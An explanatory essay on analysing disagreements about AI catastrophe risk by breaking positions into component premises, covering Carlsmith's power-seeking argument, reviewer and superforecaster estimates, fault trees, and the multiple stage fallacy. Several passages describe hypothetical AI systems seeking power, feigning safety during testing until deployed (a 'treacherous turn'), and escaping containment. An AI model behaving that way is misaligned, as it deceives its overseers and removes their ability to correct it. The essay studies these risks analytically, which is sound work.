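# Mapping disagreements about AI risk by breaking positions into component questions

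## What it means to divide a disagreement into parts

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and they usually express the disagreement as a difference between probabilities, informally called p(doom). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, about 20% from Elon Musk, and 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, calls any figure a wild guess but thinks the outcome is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports a median estimate of 0.12% in a sceptical group and 20% in a worried group for an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

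One way to study a disagreement about AI risk is to divide each side's view into answers to smaller questions and compare the answers. These questions might include when very capable AI will arrive, whether people will be able to control it, and what would happen if they could not.

An overall figure can be correct and still be useless for a decision. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, retells a case from Kees van der Heijden's 1996 book on scenario planning. Strategists at a maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast world demand for computing power but had not seriously considered what kind of machine would supply it. Even an accurate forecast of the total would not have helped them anticipate laptops and game consoles.

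### The event, the date and the route

People who quote a p(doom) often mean different events. Some mean extinction, according to Axios, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Academic writing has the same problem. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, often could not tell whether the two sides of the debate used "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" for different categories. The AI executive Aidan Gomez, a critic of the focus on existential risk, switches between "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks". Yoshua Bengio, who takes the risk seriously, appears to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms.

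Swoboda and colleagues propose to reserve "existential" mainly for extinction, since most of the discussion is about that. This makes the word clearer, but it would exclude a future in which people live on under permanent AI rule. The philosopher Toby Ord's broader definition also counts irreversible dystopias, so somebody who expects that future could honestly put existential risk at 1% or 60%, depending on how the question is worded.

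Where a source does give a threshold, the thresholds are far apart. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of a California law on large AI developers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate 24 kinds of AI risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of a survey of experts, practised forecasters and the public in May and June 2026. Together with the study of sceptical and worried forecasters, they supply four definitions:

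| Source | Term | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| AGORA (California law) | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophic harm | For example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion lost, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Global catastrophe | More than 10% of the people alive die within five years |
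| Rosenberg and colleagues | Existential catastrophe | Extinction, or world output below $1 trillion a year or population below 1 million for at least a million years |

The choice matters a good deal for how a result sounds. The experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, which looks like near-panic until one notices that a financial loss of $100 billion is enough. (Victims reported nearly $21 billion of losses from cybercrime to the FBI in 2025 alone.)

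Dates and background assumptions also change the estimates. In the Forecasting Research Institute survey, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. For a catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity, the median was 0.08% by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and 10% by 2100 if it progresses rapidly. The same panel's medians for the same catastrophe therefore differ by a factor of 125, depending on the date and the pace of progress. A difference that large, about the size of the gap between the sceptical and the worried forecasters, can arise without any disagreement between people.

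People can also disagree about the route by which AI would cause a catastrophe. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts every way in which AI could kill all or nearly all humans by whether anyone intended the killing and, if so, whether it was a state, an institution, an individual or the AI itself. In the paper's example of an unintended case, machines gradually take over farmland because solar panels pay better than crops, and people starve. The five routes cover every case because the sorting questions leave no gap, but they call for quite different precautions. Screening orders of synthetic DNA might stop an individual with a pathogen but would not prevent the loss of farmland. Survey answers mix the routes together, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their experts may have pictured different causal pathways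 to the same threshold.

### How strong the evidence is

Two people could each give a 10% chance to the same event, by the same date and route, and still mean different things by the number. People inside an AI company can use it as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, as Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) explains, while most of the public hears something like the failure rate of an aircraft.

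*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes that policymakers keep asking experts for a probability, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers give three numbers that add up to one: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N), and ignorance (I). The brief derives two measures from these numbers.

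- Belief is C, the weight of the evidence in favour.
- Plausibility is 1 − N, whatever remains after subtracting the evidence against.

The ordinary probability is C/(C + N), which leaves out ignorance. Lohn illustrates this with a six-sided die of which the observer has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief in a star is 1/6, because only one side is known to have a star. Plausibility is 4/6, because the three unseen sides might all have stars too. The ordinary probability is 1/3, because it counts only the three sides the observer has seen.

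Two experts who both put the probability of catastrophe at 25% can have very different triplets [C, N, I]. The first expert's could be [0.25, 0.75, 0], in which case Belief and Plausibility are both 0.25 and the expert claims to know everything relevant. The second expert's could be [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with a Belief of 0.001 and a Plausibility of 0.997, which means the expert has almost no evidence either way. Moving 0.001 from N to C would raise the second expert's probability from 25% to 50%, but the first expert's only to 25.1%.

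The most useful consequence for studying disagreement is that two groups can have the same Belief but very different probabilities. Lohn constructs a case in which sceptics hold [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and worried experts hold [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], which gives probabilities of 0.1% and 25% respectively. The groups agree on the strength of the case for catastrophe and differ only on the strength of the case against it and how much they do not know. So far this is only a mathematical possibility, because nobody has asked the real groups the extra questions.

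The arithmetic becomes less reliable when an analyst combines several experts' answers. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe. If the rest of each answer represents ignorance, their combined Belief is 0.32 and their Plausibility is 1. If the rest represents certainty that there will be no catastrophe, one standard rule gives 0.042 for both measures, and another gives a Belief of 0.03 and a Plausibility of 0.32. Lohn calls this an important shortcoming and adds that experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probability. The two extra questions still seem worth asking, even if the analyst distrusts the formulas.

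### Positions and their components

A *component question* is one of the smaller questions that make up a larger one, stated with its possible answers. The answers may be a list ("by 2030", "by 2050", "later or never") or a range of probabilities. A *position* is a person's or group's answers to the component questions of a dispute, together with the conclusion they draw. A *premise* is a statement from which someone draws a conclusion, so an answer to a component question is usually a premise.

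A *configuration* is a set of answers, one to each component question, whether or not anyone holds that combination. Five questions with three possible answers each give 3⁵ = 243 configurations, and a debate between two camps, each with a settled view, covers two of them.

The type of premise in dispute determines what sort of work could end the disagreement. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) distinguish five types, which they used to build software that identifies premises in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast. Most of the examples below come from guests on that podcast.

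| Type | Subject | Example | What could resolve a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is true now | Nobody has ever kept a complex program free of bugs indefinitely | Collecting data |
| Forecast | What will be true | AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep pace | Evidence that accumulates with time |
| Causal | What leads to what | Personal AI assistants would block manipulation by hostile AI, as a filter blocks spam | Research and critical tests |
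| Definitional | What a word covers | Permanent loss of control counts as an existential catastrophe | Translating between usages |
| Evaluative | What is desirable | A change that benefits people on average still demands urgent help for those it harms | Negotiation, reframing or a political settlement |

Real disputes combine these types in different proportions. LeCun and Yampolskiy, as Koçak and colleagues read them, both regard extinction as unacceptable. They disagree about a forecast (will capability arrive gradually?), a causal question (could many well-behaved AI systems make a failure recoverable?) and a factual one (does the historical pattern of countermeasures apply to dangers that allow no second chance?). Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, and the investor Ray Dalio agree that AI will eliminate jobs. They disagree on two causal questions, who gains and whether the labour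 market will correct itself, and on two evaluative ones, whether the change is desirable and whether it warrants urgent policy. In a dispute about AI companions, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that conversational AI reduces loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not contest her measurements but prefers human company, so further measurement of loneliness would not address his objection.

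The scheme is weaker when the subject is extinction. Forecasts can normally be checked by setting an objective measure and a deadline, then waiting, which is how Harford describes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's method. This works poorly for a prediction that everyone will die, because nobody would be left to confirm it. A newer project involving Tetlock instead asks about losses of different sizes, from a thousand deaths up to a tenth of the world's population, in the hope that the smaller losses, which people can observe, are informative about the larger ones.

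The other weak point is the sorting itself, because misclassifying a disagreement leads people to the wrong remedy. Yampolskiy's premise is that controlling superintelligence permanently is like building a perpetual safety machine, and Koçak and colleagues classify this premise as definitional. But someone who rejects it is probably making a claim about how AI systems behave, and translating between two vocabularies would not resolve that disagreement.

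### A worked example

Suppose there is only one route to existential catastrophe. Very capable AI arrives by 2050, it escapes human control, and its escape leads to the catastrophe. Four hypothetical people each estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier steps have happened. Each person's overall probability of catastrophe is the product of their three estimates.

| | AI arrives | It escapes control | Catastrophe follows | Overall |
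|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 25% | 50% | 10% |
| Bruno | 25% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
| Carla | 80% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Dev | 80% | 5% | 50% | 2% |

A survey that asked only for the last column would show Anna and Bruno in perfect agreement, though they disagree on every component question. If they learned that very capable AI had arrived, Anna's figure would rise to 12.5% and Bruno's to 40%.

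Carla and Dev seem to belong to opposed camps because their overall figures differ by a factor of ten, but they disagree only about control. If they agreed on that question, their figures would match, so they have no reason to argue about timelines.

### Three claims to test

Dividing positions takes effort, and real people are rarely as neat as Carla and Dev. Three claims would justify the trouble.

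One claim is that dividing a disagreement exposes its cruxes. A crux is a question whose answer would change what a person believes about the main question, as the control question would for Carla and Dev. Finding questions whose answers people on both sides expect to shift their views substantially would support the claim, especially if those answers are due within a few years. It would count against the claim if answering the best questions anyone could find barely narrowed the gap, or if people agreed on all the components and still disagreed about the conclusion.

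Dividing a disagreement might also expose inconsistencies, meaning answers that one person cannot hold together. If Carla gave the three answers in the table and then an overall figure of 2%, she would have to revise at least one of them. Evidence that division exposes real inconsistencies would be clashes that persist after everyone understands the questions in the same way, and that people correct once they see them. Clashes that disappear when the questions are reworded would suggest that the questionnaire had produced them. So would a route to catastrophe missing from the list, since a person's overall figure may properly include that risk.

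The remaining claim concerns combinations of views that nobody has examined. With 243 possible combinations and two camps, unexamined ones are easy to find, so their number alone doesn't support the claim. Supporting it requires a consistent combination that the existing literature has overlooked and that would change what somebody ought to do if it were true. The claim fails if the unexamined combinations are all impossible or trivial, or if which ones count as unexamined depends on how the analyst worded the questions.

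## Dividing the case for AI risk into premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, who worked at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, divided the case for AI risk into six premises and put a probability on each. He considered one route to catastrophe, in which people build AI systems with objectives they didn't intend, the systems seek power because it helps with almost any objective, and humanity permanently loses control to them.

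The argument is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans based on a reasonably accurate picture of what gaining power over people would achieve. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning, strategically aware). Each probability below assumes that all earlier premises are true.

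| Premise | What happens by 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty | APS systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
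| High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Disempowerment | Some of this power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe | The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The premise about alignment difficulty compares how hard it is to build safe systems with how hard it is to build dangerous ones that people would still want to deploy. Few people would want to deploy an obviously dangerous system, however easy it was to build, and Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems. A system could pass the tests by pretending to be safe, but only if deployment served its goals and nobody noticed the pretence. Developers might also deploy a system they had doubts about because a competitor was about to deploy one.

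The estimate for disempowerment is 40% because an accident could be very expensive and still fall far short of ending human control. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith thinks governments and companies might still recall products, change laws or agree on international bans after damage on that scale.

The catastrophe premise is mostly a value judgment. Carlsmith uses Ord's broad definition of catastrophe, so whether the premise is true depends on how good a future under AI control would be. Someone who expects AI systems to create a good future without human control could accept all the other premises and reject this one, and no experiment on AI systems would settle that disagreement.

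In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%. The note announcing this gives only the new total, so readers cannot tell which premise's probability changed, even though the report was designed to make such changes visible. The original estimate was already unstable. Using low and high probabilities for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on mood and on which considerations were salient.

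The argument can also be divided differently. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes closely related claims but includes the precondition that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. A system would need to know this in order to behave well during testing and badly afterward. Carlsmith's argument has no separate premise for this knowledge, so two people who disagreed about whether systems will have it would appear to disagree about how difficult alignment is.

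### Where the reviewers disagree

Open Philanthropy asked outside readers to review the draft, and twelve of them agreed to have their comments published. Most also gave a probability for each premise. The last column gives each reviewer's own overall figure, which need not equal the product of the other columns.

| | Timelines | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | High-impact failures | Disempower-ment | Catastrophe | Overall |
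|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 65% |
| Eli Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| Ben Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 12% |
| Neel Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Christian Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2% |
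| David Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | none given | 2% |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% |
| David Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% |

The table omits two reviewers. Nate Soares merged several premises and put the total above 77%, and an anonymous computer scientist left one premise blank and put the total below 0.001%. Soares's estimate is more than three million times Thorstad's.

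Wallace and the anonymous engineer both put the overall risk at 2%, so the last column alone does not show how they disagree. Wallace doubted that APS systems would arrive by 2070 but was fairly pessimistic about what they would do. The engineer thought their arrival nearly certain but expected people to respond to early warnings before a trillion-dollar failure. If both learned that APS systems had arrived and kept their other answers, Wallace's estimate would rise to about 17% and the engineer's only to 2.5%.

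Thorstad's total is so low because of his answers on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Replacing those with Carlsmith's answers would raise his total from 0.00002% to 0.7%, a little above Aschenbrenner's.

Leaving Thorstad out, eight reviewers answered all six questions, so we can estimate how much each premise contributes to the spread in their products. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, and a premise's share of the spread is the covariance of its logarithm with that sum, divided by the variance of the sum. Alignment difficulty and disempowerment contribute about a quarter each, timelines a fifth, high-impact failures a sixth, catastrophe a tenth and incentives about 2%. With only eight people these shares are rough, and about two-thirds of the contribution from high-impact failures comes from Kokotajlo and the engineer. Still, they show that no single premise accounts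 for most of the disagreement and that incentives would be a poor topic for a debate among these reviewers.

The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about the same premises and found a different pattern. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, mostly about events within two years. The participants first answered alone, then challenged one another's views on a shared platform and gave their final answers in May 2023.

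| | Carlsmith | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| Overall | 5% | 1% |

The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about everything up to and including alignment difficulty. Multiplying their medians gives a 42% chance that people will have strong reasons to build APS systems and find safe ones much harder to build, against Carlsmith's 21%. If both of those things happen, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5% using the superforecasters' medians and 25% using Carlsmith's probabilities. The largest difference is on disempowerment, where Carlsmith's probability is eight times theirs.

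The superforecasters' six medians multiply to 0.2%, but their overall median was 1%. The figures differ because multiplying a group's medians need not reproduce the group's view of the whole. With either figure, the superforecasters and Carlsmith clearly disagree over whether people could recover from a serious AI failure, so an attempt to bring them together could focus on that question and leave out timelines.

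### From a chain to a network

A chain of premises describes only one route to its conclusion, and each premise matters only through its effect on the final product of the probabilities. Other researchers have tried structures that can represent more than this.

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, used a fault tree, a diagram in which engineers trace a failure back to its possible causes. They applied it to a dispute between the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel about an AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human abilities. Three of Bostrom and Goertzel's disagreements correspond to branches of the tree.

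- Bostrom thinks an AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over, which he calls a treacherous turn. Goertzel expects an AI with bad values to give itself away before it learns to deceive people, because a web of lies is hard to maintain. Baum and colleagues call this the sordid stumble.
- Bostrom thinks giving an AI human values is very difficult. Goertzel regards it as harder than teaching most concepts but not extraordinarily hard.
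- Bostrom expects an AI to protect whatever goals it has, since changing them would make them less likely to be achieved. Goertzel thinks that superintelligent minds may converge on a shared set of values, which people might find acceptable.

Baum and colleagues then assigned numbers to the two positions. The final column shows the weight they gave Bostrom's side of each question.

| Event | Bostrom | Goertzel | Weight on Bostrom |
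|---|---|---|---|
| Containment of the AI fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Humans fail to give it safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| It fails to give itself safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Product | 0.51 | 0.10 | |

Neither Bostrom nor Goertzel supplied these probabilities, and the paper presents them as illustrations made with little effort. The model sets three other factors to 1, including the chance that anyone builds a self-improving AI. The totals are therefore very weak evidence of the actual risk, or even of how worried either man is.

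Baum and colleagues gave more weight to Goertzel's views on containment and on human control of the AI's goals, and to Bostrom's view on whether the AI would improve its own goals. Neither man holds this combination of views, so someone choosing only between their overall positions would not have considered it. The weighted combination gives a risk of about 0.25.

In the model, the dispute also affects whether to confine an AI, for example by keeping it off the internet. Confinement makes containment more likely to succeed but may give the AI less opportunity to learn human values. Suppose it halved the chance of containment failing and made it certain that humans would fail to give the AI safe goals. The risk would then fall from 0.51 to 0.29 using the numbers for Bostrom, because he had little hope of safe goals anyway, but rise from 0.10 to 0.125 using the numbers for Goertzel. Bostrom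 has recommended an isolated project and Goertzel an open one.

Every gate in the fault tree is an AND, so catastrophe requires every event to happen and the probabilities multiply, as they would in a chain without branches. In the tree, an AI with good initial goals can never cause a catastrophe, but the paper itself raises the possibility that such an AI would drift towards bad values if superintelligent minds converge.

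*Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (Cottier and Shah, 2019) maps disputed hypotheses to scenarios and research strategies rather than to a single conclusion, using arrows labelled yes, no or defer. One hypothesis is that the first AI able to match humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. People who accept it have more reason to fear unforeseeable failures, and so to want something close to a proof of safety before deployment. People who instead expect a collection of specialised AI services have more reason to rely on correcting mistakes as they appear.

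One belief can bear on several conclusions. Someone who does not expect AI capability to jump suddenly has an argument for learning by trial and error, but could still fear "creeping failure", the map's term for small problems accumulating while society comes to depend on AI. Cottier and Shah describe the arrows as flows of evidence, so a reader may accept a hypothesis without accepting the conclusion its arrow points to.

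The map has no probabilities. Cottier and Shah also left out several premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, so the map can easily miss disagreements between that community and its critics. One of these premises is orthogonality, the idea that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal. Goertzel's suggestion about converging values comes close to denying that this would hold in practice.

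*Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) built on this map and added software that can take probability estimates. The model covers arguments from analogy, routes to high-level machine intelligence, the speed of progress, whether training might produce systems that pursue their own goals, the effects of safety research, and ways people might lose control. An arrow from one question to another means learning the answer to the first should change the probability of the second, whether or not the first causes the second.

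A small example shows why those arrows matter. Suppose there is an even chance that AI capability will jump suddenly. After a jump, people would have a 90% chance of missing the early warnings and a 90% chance of failing to correct the problem. Without one, each failure would have a 10% chance. Averaged over the two cases, each failure has a 50% chance, and somebody who multiplied those figures would put the chance of both at 25%. The correct answer is

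½ × 0.9 × 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41.

A chain can also produce the right answer, but only if the person filling it in realises that the second figure should be 82%, since people who have missed the warnings are probably living through a jump. A network includes the jump as a separate question, and the 82% is calculated from the answers.

A network requires answers to more questions. If the answer to a yes-or-no question depends on four others, a full table for it needs 16 probabilities, one for each combination of their answers. Software may reduce the work of drawing the network, but faster drawing doesn't help anyone choose the probabilities. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to turn written arguments, including Carlsmith's, into networks in minutes rather than weeks, though Meyer calls the extraction imperfect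 and its validation preliminary.

### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages that Trump had to pass and gave him at most a 50% chance at each. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Trump had passed four of them by late March. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 75%.

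The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used this case to argue that people can make almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into stages. He identified several ways this happens.

One error is failing to update on the earlier stages. If Trump has won four stages, he is a stronger candidate than Silver had supposed, so his chance of winning the next one should be higher. People find this adjustment hard even when they know they should make it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing it happen. Another error is treating an optional stage as necessary. Silver's list included a contested convention, but Trump won so many delegates that it never took place.

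People also avoid extreme probabilities. If ten steps are each 98% likely, the chance that all ten happen is 82%. A cautious person who gives each step 80% ends up with 11%, and a sceptic who wants a lower number can add more steps. Yudkowsky concluded that nobody should use the method.

The multiplication is correct, since the chance that A, B and C all happen equals the chance of A, times the chance of B given A, times the chance of C given both. Errors come from the numbers people supply or from the claim that every step is required.

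Kaufman (2016) made this defence in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* after Yudkowsky criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing dead people in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman had used conditional probabilities and had considered other routes to revival but thought them too unlikely to matter. He conceded that it is hard to fully imagine being in a world where the earlier steps have happened. He also admitted that an early version of his model had so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure.

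Kaufman's evidence for estimating in stages comes from business. Companies estimate what share of potential customers will buy something by estimating the share that passes each stage, and he reports that this works much better than guessing the total. He gives no figures. Companies can also correct their estimates by counting the customers who pass each stage, which isn't possible for AI risk because we can't observe many civilisations building APS systems.

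Carlsmith anticipated the objection and replied that using few premises can also mislead, by hiding how many things must be true for the conclusion to hold. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He considered the check weak because he was already used to thinking in terms of the original six premises.

*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) claims that multiplying stages gives systematically low answers, and its author was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct. The reviews of Carlsmith's report offer only mixed support. Kokotajlo, who worried about the fallacy, gave an overall figure of 65% although his premises multiply to 44%. Other routes to catastrophe could explain some of that gap. But Lifland reached 30% using the same six premises, and even Kokotajlo's product is far from small, so multiplying six stages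 need not give a low total if the individual probabilities are as high as 90%.

### Steps to disaster or requirements for safety

Soares and Lifland raised a different objection, to the direction of the argument. In Carlsmith's chain, catastrophe requires six things to go wrong, so humanity is safe if any one of them doesn't happen. Soares thought it more natural to ask what has to go right. Lifland wanted more focus on reaching a state where catastrophe is very unlikely, rather than on avoiding one particular disaster.

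The estimated probability of disaster can nearly double depending on whether the premises are steps to disaster or requirements for safety. Suppose a woman thinks disaster requires six steps and gives each an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Her probability of disaster is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If asked about safety instead, she might list three requirements: researchers must find a method of making AI safe, every major developer must use it, and it must keep working as AI improves. If she gives each of these 80% as well, her probability of safety is 0.8³, or 51%, which leaves a 49% chance of disaster.

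She was pessimistic about every step on the first day and optimistic about every requirement on the second, yet her second answer gives the higher chance of disaster. If disaster and safety are the only two outcomes, she must revise some of her estimates. Raising her estimate for each safety requirement from 80% to 90% would be enough, since that gives a 27% chance of disaster, and few people could say confidently which of those two figures they meant.

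Carlsmith rewrote the argument in positive terms, with premises such as "it won't be possible and financially feasible to build APS AI systems", and the result still matched the original. But the argument's structure is the same, since any one of the positive premises is still enough to avoid the catastrophe. The rewording therefore does not address Soares's view that several things must go right together.

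The case for AI risk can be divided into steps that must all happen for disaster to occur, or into requirements that must all be met for safety. The first division fits well if a single effective law could prevent disaster, and the second fits better if one careless developer could cause it whatever the others do. The real situation may have elements of both. If people disagree about which division fits, comparing the probabilities they assign to the premises will not reveal that disagreement.

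### How division changes judgments

Psychologists have found that how a question is divided affects people's answers even when its meaning stays the same. *Support Theory* (Tversky and Koehler, 1994) proposes that people judge the probability of a description of an event rather than the event itself. Replacing a general description with a list of cases, which psychologists call unpacking, brings to mind possibilities that people would otherwise overlook. People asked to estimate the chance that someone died of "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" give a higher figure than people asked about "natural causes", though both phrases cover the same deaths.

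The experiments confirmed that unpacking a hypothesis raises its judged probability and that unpacking the alternative lowers it. When people judged several mutually exclusive possibilities separately, their answers tended to add up to more than the whole. To rule out the possibility that people were simply taking a hint from the choice of examples, the researchers used a random number instead. Each participant estimated the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own telephone number. The percentages still added up to more than 100. The effect was generally weaker when people judged frequencies than when they judged probabilities.

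Unpacking has the opposite effect to the multiple stage fallacy. People's estimate of a catastrophe's probability tends to fall when it is divided into steps that must all happen, and to rise when it is divided into alternative routes. An author who lists five ways AI could kill everyone should therefore expect readers to become more worried, even if they already believed everything on the list. A list of ways governments could stop a dangerous AI should reassure readers.

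However, Wisniewski and colleagues found no general tendency for unpacking a description to raise estimates. They compared judgments of general descriptions with judgments of equivalent unpacked ones and varied how typical the named cases were. Naming atypical cases lowered estimates, possibly because people read a description narrowly, in terms of the examples given. A survey that illustrated "AI catastrophe" with a single bizarre scenario might therefore get lower estimates than one that gave no example.

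Missing branches cause a separate problem. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people different versions of a tree. A tree for a car that won't start might have branches for the battery, the fuel system and "all other problems". Deleting the fuel branch should move its probability to "all other problems", but people were quite insensitive to what a tree left out. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches had only small effects, while presenting one branch as two separate ones made it seem more important.

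Carlsmith's list is open to the same mistake. He points out that a power-seeking catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true, for instance if someone built a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity or deployed one by accident. The product is therefore a lower bound on the risk he is estimating. He allowed a percentage point or two for the missing scenarios, an adjustment he called especially unprincipled. If people barely notice missing branches, he and his reviewers are poorly placed to judge whether two points is enough.

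### When to trust a premise chain

Carlsmith's chain of premises is a weak source for an overall probability, even if its structure is right, because nobody can estimate the chance of humanity recovering from a trillion-dollar AI failure to within ten percentage points. Lowering each of his answers by ten points would reduce the total to 1.6%, and raising each by ten points (or to 100%, for the last) would increase it to 13%.

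A comparison between two people's estimates is more reliable than either estimate alone. If both understate the same step by the same proportion, dividing one estimate by the other cancels the error. A missing route also distorts the comparison less, provided the two people give it similar weight. The superforecasters' figures therefore help show where they differ from Carlsmith, even to a reader who trusts neither 5% nor 1%.

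The total from a chain of premises deserves confidence when no stage can be skipped and each estimate rests on cases in which the earlier stages happened, as with a company's sales records. Nobody has such records for AI risk, so the next best thing is to test whether the total changes when the questions are asked differently. An analyst can ask for an overall estimate before showing anyone the premises, merge two steps or split one, and rewrite the argument as a list of things that must go right. The analyst should also ask separately how likely the catastrophe is by any route the premises leave out. If the total stays about the same throughout, it probably reflects what the person believes. If it moves from 26% to 49%, the person has not yet settled on a view, and it would be premature to debate somebody else over a difference of that size.

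## Cruxes and how to measure them

When a person's answers to the component questions are stable, an analyst can ask which questions are cruxes, meaning that a different answer would change that person's conclusion.

People can disagree sharply about a question that isn't a crux for any of them. In the study of sceptical and worried forecasters by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median worried participant gave an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment, while the median sceptic gave 10%. But the median participant in each group expected that learning the answer would not change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

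A strong argument may not contain a crux either. Suppose someone has three good reasons for thinking AI is dangerous and considers each sufficient on its own. Refuting one of them won't change their conclusion, even though that same reason might have persuaded a newcomer.

Some people also use "crux" for an unlikely event that would cause a large change of mind. Rosenberg and colleagues call such an event a red flag. The median sceptic gave a 0.25% chance that AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. These disasters would raise the median sceptical estimate of existential catastrophe from 0.1% to 1.3%, but they probably won't happen, and their absence would barely change a sceptic's estimate. A question is a crux in the stricter sense only if it still matters after weighting each answer by its probability.

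### Double crux

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which teaches reasoning skills, developed a procedure called double crux for finding a question on which both sides of a disagreement depend. Sabien (2017), in *Double crux*, set it out for the public. In outline it goes like this:

1. Two people state their disagreement precisely enough that both know what is in dispute.
2. Each looks for a statement that supports their own view and whose falsity would change their mind.
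3. They compare notes, looking for one statement that matters to both and about which they disagree.
4. They discuss that statement in place of the original one, and repeat the steps if they get stuck.

Suppose Ines wants an AI company to delay a release for six weeks of outside testing and Omar wants the company to release now. Ines would drop her demand if she learned that testers rarely find anything serious in six weeks, and Omar would support the delay if he learned that they often do. They share a crux, so they can look up what testers have found instead of arguing about the company's duties. If Omar cared only about the cost of the delay, the two would have separate cruxes, and settling hers would not change his mind.

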